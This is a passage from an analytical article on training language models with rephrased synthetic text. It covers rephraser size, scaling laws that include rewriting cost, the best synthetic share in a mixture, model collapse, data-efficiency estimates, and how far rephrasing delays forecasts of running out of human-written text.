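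Larger rephrasers have some benefit that the average does not show. With the math format and the 1.2-billion-parameter student, scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose with each increase in rephraser size, from 10.6 to 14.3. SQuAD scores fell from 53.8 with the 1-billion rephraser to 42.1 with the 27-billion one. When SQuAD is excluded, the average is a few tenths of a point higher with the largest rephraser than with the 1-billion one. That gain would hardly justify 27 times the computation, but a developer who cares mainly about math might still choose the larger rephraser.

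### When rewriting pays

Roberts and colleagues built the cost of rewriting into a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into it. For a student with S parameters, D training tokens, a rephrased share m and T unique real tokens, their law is

L = A/S^a + B/D^b + E(m) + F(m, D, T)

This extends the earlier loss curve with a term for the student's size, and the floor, E(m), now depends on the mixture:

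E(m) = E₀ − p·log(1 − (1 − u)m) − q·log(v + (1 − v)m)

The term with p is the penalty for removing real text, and the term with q is the benefit of adding rephrased text. The constants u and v describe how well each kind of text covers what the other covers better. F is a penalty for repetition, which applies once the student has seen all the real text more than once:

F = P(1 − m)^s · max(0, (1 − m)D/T − 1)

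Rephrasing therefore lowers the minimum that the loss approaches without changing the rate of approach. The team checked this across a 3,333-fold range of computation, and the gains fell close to a single curve.

**When computation is scarce and real text is plentiful.** The team mixed FineWeb-Edu with FinePhrase rewrites in eleven proportions and fitted the law to about 600 runs. The best share of rephrased text was below 10% for the smallest budget, 3 × 10^18 operations, and 32% for 10^22 operations. The share rises because rewriting takes less computation relative to training as the student gets bigger. The team then trained four 22-billion-parameter students on 76 billion tokens each and measured their loss in bits per byte on Paloma, a benchmark of 16 kinds of text.

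| Rephrased share | Paloma loss (lower is better) | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 59.4% |

At the 32% share, rewriting added less than 2% to the cost of the run. The loss fell by 7%, but accuracy on questions barely changed. Programming code, one of Paloma's 16 sources, accounts for a third of the improvement in loss. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, while SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code. The loss didn't improve on ordinary web text from C4.

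The estimated token speedup depends heavily on which fit is used. One fit implies that a student trained on real text alone would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture at 10^22 operations. Another fit, which includes more of the runs, gives 12 times, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 45. The share of rephrased text need not be exact, because a mixture with 10% rephrased text already gets about nine tenths of the reduction in the floor, according to the fitted curve.

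When DCLM replaced FineWeb-Edu, the best share fell to about 8% and the gain fell to 0.006 bits per byte, a fourteenth of the gain on FineWeb-Edu. For the larger of the two students in that test, with 669 million parameters, the team's fitted law for DCLM equates this gain to training on roughly 1.1x as many tokens. The rewriting would take about 13% extra compute, which cancels the gain. Rewriting would add proportionally less compute for a much larger student, which might still benefit overall. The result agrees with the tutorial test on DCLM, and together they are the best evidence that rephrasing adds little to strong web text.

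**When real text is scarce.** In this setting, Roberts and colleagues allowed only 5 billion real tokens and no strong outside rephraser. The students had between 550 million and 3 billion parameters, and each had a rephraser of the same size trained on the same 5 billion tokens. The rephrasers learned to follow the prompts by training on just 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, so they could gain little outside knowledge from it. Because the rephraser and student are the same size (G = S), writing a token takes two thirds as much compute as training on it.

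Rewriting became worthwhile once the alternative was repeating the real text many times. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the best share of rephrased text rose from 13% with a budget equal to three passes over the real text to 71% with a budget of 24 passes. At the largest budget, training on real text alone ended with a Paloma loss of 1.51, or 1.24 at its best saved checkpoint, while the best mixture reached about 1.16. On question answering, real text alone remained better up to a budget of six passes. These budgets exclude the compute used to train the rephraser, which equals one more pass and matters mainly for the smallest budgets.

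Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that paraphrases help larger models less. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on a fixed amount of real text plus up to 16 SmolLM2 paraphrases of each document, and estimated how much new real text the paraphrases were worth. That value levels off as paraphrases are added, and the maximum falls steeply with model size. At 20 real tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that unlimited paraphrases are worth new real text equal to 18 times the original corpus for a model with 50 million parameters, 0.7 times for one with 600 million and 0.03 times for one with 7 billion. They conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective from 7 billion parameters upward, even without counting the compute needed to generate the paraphrases.

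Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter student as a counterexample, but the two groups measured different things. Qin and colleagues tested students on held-out text from the same corpus as the real training text, where rephrasing helps least. On C4, RefinedWeb and Wikipedia, Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was zero at every budget they tested. The 7-billion figure is also an extrapolation to models 12 times larger than any in the experiments.

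Benchmark scores show no such decline so far. Niklaus and colleagues repeated their comparison of FineWeb-HQ with and without tables at four student sizes with several random seeds. The tables added 4.7 points for students with 500 million parameters and 5.2 points for students with 6.2 billion. Both gains were much larger than the variation between seeds. The runs were short and used FineWeb-HQ as the baseline, so they don't show whether large students would gain as much over DCLM.

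## Real text still needed, and the forecasts of when it runs out

Rephrasing helps most when a developer would otherwise repeat the same real text many times. Its effect on the supply of training text therefore depends on how much real text a model still needs.

### How much of the mixture can be rephrased

Kang and colleagues ran the largest test of mixing ratios, training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their real text was unfiltered Common Crawl, and Mistral 7B rephrased pages from it as clean prose or as questions and answers. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained only on the unfiltered pages. At large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds real text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than real text alone.

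A mixture of two datasets can beat either one alone because each has gaps. Kang and colleagues found that loss was high on words that are common in the test text but rare in the training text, and no single dataset covered them all. Rephrased text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because Common Crawl matched the test text's word frequencies most closely and still didn't give the best results.

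In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. That figure is approximate because none of the ten shares the team lists for the search falls between 20% and 50%. The exact ratio also mattered little, since mixtures with one third and two thirds rephrased text performed about equally well.

Niklaus and colleagues found that a much higher share of rephrased text worked best. When they varied the share from 10% to 90%, benchmark scores peaked at 16.8 between 60% and 80%, compared with 13.8 for the baseline.

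The results probably differ mainly because the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of text from the Pile. People wrote most of that text, so a model trained on less human writing predicts it less well. Niklaus and colleagues used 12 benchmarks that consist largely of questions, and their rephrased text has a similar format. The quality of the real text can't explain the difference. Niklaus and colleagues mixed in FineWeb-HQ, which scores below DCLM on their benchmarks, so replacing much of it does little harm, but Kang and colleagues' unfiltered pages should have been even easier to replace.

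The best share of synthetic text also rises when real text is scarce. Kim and colleagues had only 200 million real tokens, so the alternative to synthetic text was to repeat pages the student model had already seen many times. Their students did best when 75% to 90% of training came from a stream made up mostly of synthetic text, even though they were evaluated by their loss on ordinary web text, which favors real data.

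Students do worse with no real text at all. Niklaus and colleagues trained on four rephrased formats alone, then with FineWeb-HQ as half of the mixture:

| Format | Rephrased text only | Half FineWeb-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Question lists | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

FineWeb-HQ alone scored 11.82, so every format beat its source text even with none of that text in the mixture. Niklaus and colleagues say real text helps mainly by restoring common-sense skills. Their detailed scores don't support this for the three formats that gained most, where common-sense tests account for between a tenth and a sixth of the improvement. For question lists and tutorials, about half or more of the improvement comes from SQuAD v2, the reading test.

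Maini and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with WRAP. When they dropped the real C4 text, perplexity rose on several parts of the Pile. They attributed the rise to the tags and styles found in real pages, which the clean rewrites lack. Accuracy on question-answering tests fell less.

### Model collapse

The main theoretical objection to training on synthetic text is model collapse. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described how rare content disappears and quality declines when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that even a single round of training on synthetic data can harm a model, even when only 1% of the data is synthetic. Their language-model evidence for the 1% figure came from a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

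Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rephrased text, since mixing it in lowered the estimated floor on the loss. Their results for textbooks written from scratch were closer to the prediction. Models trained only on these textbooks had notably higher loss, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks did worse than Common Crawl alone. Rephrased text plausibly does better because its content comes from a new real page each time, which keeps it varied.

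This evidence covers only one generation. Mistral 7B rewrote web pages and the student models trained on the result, but no student then rewrote text to train another model. An average loss can also hide the disappearance of rare facts. The results are evidence against the claim that any synthetic text does damage, but they don't test the repeated cycle that the original theory describes.

### How far a fixed stock stretches

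Rephrasing has to beat plain repetition, which doesn't require generating any new text. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard result from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), that up to four passes over a text are worth almost as much as new text, but returns diminish rapidly after about 40 passes.

Kim and colleagues tuned the number of passes over the data for their 300-million-parameter baseline, so the 1.48x data efficiency they reported for rephrasing is a gain on top of repetition. The loss curve had nearly flattened by 32 rephrasings per page.

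Joining the pieces into longer documents raised data efficiency further. One method, which places all the rephrasings of a page one after another with the original at the end, reached 1.64x. In the other, the researchers cut each page into segments, and the rephraser wrote a short passage at each cut explaining how the rest follows from what came before. This method reached 1.80x. Both let the student train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit.

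*BeyondWeb*'s developers report a larger benefit in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. They trained 1-billion-parameter students for 20 billion tokens and compared four ways of filling that budget:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, repeated twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion real tokens, no repeats | 46.2 |
| 10 billion real tokens plus continuations written by Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 |
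| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

The team concludes that good synthetic data can break through the "data wall". The test is weak, though, because text wasn't scarce. Two passes are well within the range where repetition does little harm, and doubling the real text added only 0.7 points. As a general rule, the team had every method rephrase the same 10 billion tokens, but it also describes BeyondWeb as built from DCLM and doesn't specify which applied here.

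### Text that the rephraser has already read

The DatologyAI team points out another problem with its test. The model that wrote the continuations was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and may have added knowledge from that training. The same concern applies to Kim and colleagues' rephraser, though they have some evidence that added knowledge isn't the only source of their gains. The gains grew when they made the student model five times larger and kept the same rephraser. If the student had only been catching up with the rephraser, the gains should have shrunk.

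Yu and Xiong (*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, 2026) tried to keep the rephraser's own knowledge out of the rephrased text. Their method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter rephraser, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that helps the student model at its current stage. Whenever the student stops improving, they retrain the rephraser and add a new batch of text. By their own automated check, 96% of the rephraser's reformatted outputs were faithful to the source, compared with 35% before this training.

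Yu and Xiong report that SynPro yields 3.4 to 5.2 times the "effective tokens" of repetition, and 8.6 times in one setting. Effective tokens are the amount of new real text that would give the same score in a single pass. The multiple is relative to what repetition achieves, so it doesn't directly show how much real text SynPro saves. Their scores for 400-million-parameter students allow a more direct comparison:

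| Unique real tokens | Repetition | SynPro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 43.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 47.3% | 51.8% |

SynPro did better with 0.4 billion real tokens than repetition did with 1.2 billion, so it was more than three times as data-efficient on these tests. The tests probably overstate its advantage, because Yu and Xiong judged which text helps the student using FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. They state that FLAN doesn't overlap with the test items, but using it favors text that prepares a student for that kind of task. On HellaSwag, where the student picks the most likely continuation of a passage, students trained on ample new real text beat SynPro at every size.

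Yang and colleagues came closer to removing outside knowledge. They trained a model on a fixed corpus, then taught it to write one document when given a related one from the same corpus. They added the documents it wrote to the training data for a new model. These documents went beyond rephrasing. Given a forum thread about San Diego coffeehouses, for example, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines. The only outside help was a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which they used to find the related pairs.

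In the largest runs, students had 50 billion real tokens and a training budget of 1 trillion tokens. The comparison student had 482 billion unique real tokens, about 10 times as many (the figure of 20 times in the paper's abstract fits only the smaller runs). For a 3-billion-parameter student, synthetic documents recovered 49% of the question-answering accuracy gained from the extra real text, and for a 6-billion-parameter student, 58%. They recovered only about 17% and 29% of the improvement in perplexity on OpenWebText2, a set of web pages.

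These shares imply rough data efficiencies if results improve with the logarithm of the amount of unique text. Recovering a share s of the gain from R times as much unique text is then equivalent to having R^s times as much. With R = 9.6, the accuracy results are equivalent to having 3.0 and 3.7 times as much unique text, and the perplexity results to having 1.5 and 1.9 times as much.

| Experiment | Measure | Data efficiency |
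|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Loss on web text | 1.48x to 1.80x |
| Yang and colleagues | Perplexity on web text | Roughly 1.5x to 1.9x |
| Yang and colleagues | Question-answering accuracy | Roughly 3x to 4x |
| Yu and Xiong | Benchmark accuracy | More than 3x |

Across different methods, synthetic text consistently stretches a fixed stock of real text by less than 2x for predicting human writing and by about 3x for answering questions. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on a teacher model trained on more text. However, automated checks found factual errors in 6.5% of the documents from their 6-billion-parameter model and 15.1% of those from their smallest run, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

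### A model grown from 58,698 articles

The SYNTH corpus is the most extreme attempt to do without web text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes how SYNTH's developers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles, or about 80 million tokens, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 11 to 17 points higher than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs with about the same computation. On multiple-choice tests, it came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on over 200 times as many tokens.

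Part of the lead comes from practice with the multiple-choice format. The two comparison models couldn't produce valid answers until the developers gave them some brief extra training, and even then they scored no better than chance on MMLU. Niklaus and colleagues tested the 2025 release of SYNTH on their own benchmarks, where it scored 10.0 and DCLM 13.8.

SYNTH also shows the limits of a small stock of source text. The developers asked their largest model about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside the source set. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the set, and the share of its checkable claims that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined 7% of the time and kept 81% accuracy. The developers acknowledge a "hard ceiling" on what their models can know. SYNTH still depends on web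 text, because the models that wrote it had already trained on a great deal of it.

### When the text runs out

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that developers would reach the point of using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The estimate already accounts for text quality and repeated passes over the same text, so rephrasing would extend the supply only to the extent that it helps more than repetition.

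Suppose the largest training set now has D₀ tokens and grows g-fold each year, while the usable stock is S. The stock runs out after t years, when D₀·g^t = S, so

t = ln(S/D₀) / ln g

Multiplying the stock by k adds ln k / ln g years. The stock itself grows too slowly to change this much.

Training sets have grown roughly threefold a year, but growth could slow. Under the standard rule for efficient training, 100 times the computation requires 10 times the data, so fourfold yearly growth in computation requires only twofold yearly growth in data.

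| Stock multiplied by | Delay if demand triples yearly | Delay if demand doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48x | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 1.8x | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 3x | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 7.7x | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

The measured data efficiencies therefore delay the date when text runs out by between about four months and a year and a half. Uncertainty about the size of the text stock matters more, because at threefold annual growth the range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens is equivalent to about two years.

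Qwen3's training set in 2025 had about 36 trillion tokens. If training sets tripled in size each year from there, they would reach the stock of 300 trillion in about two years, and stretching that stock by 1.48x would add four months. The more of those 36 trillion tokens are synthetic, the later the date would be.

The last row of the table uses BeyondWeb's headline speedup, which shows why a token speedup shouldn't go into this formula. The 7.7x compares the number of tokens processed by two student models, neither of which was short of text. It also includes the benefit of choosing better pages, which takes a large pool of web text to produce a small one. A speedup would save real text if developers stopped at a fixed level of ability, but so far they have tended to use such savings to train more capable models.

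Rephrasing can also add to the supply by making discarded pages usable. Niklaus and colleagues trained a student on low-quality FineWeb pages, and it scored 8.8. When they rewrote such pages as tutorials and mixed them half and half with FineWeb-HQ, the score rose to 13.0, compared with 11.8 for FineWeb-HQ alone. When they mixed the same rewrites with DCLM instead, the score fell from 13.8 to 12.6. However, the DCLM baseline used fresh text, and a developer who had run out of it would have to compare the rewrites with another pass over pages already used.

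The potential gain is large, since leading filters discard around 90% of web text. If rewriting made all of it as useful as the text they keep, the stock would grow tenfold and last about two years longer at threefold annual growth. The gain in practice has been much smaller. NVIDIA's rewrites of low-quality pages added 336 billion tokens to the 4.4 trillion real tokens in Nemotron-CC, an 8% increase that would delay exhaustion by less than a month.
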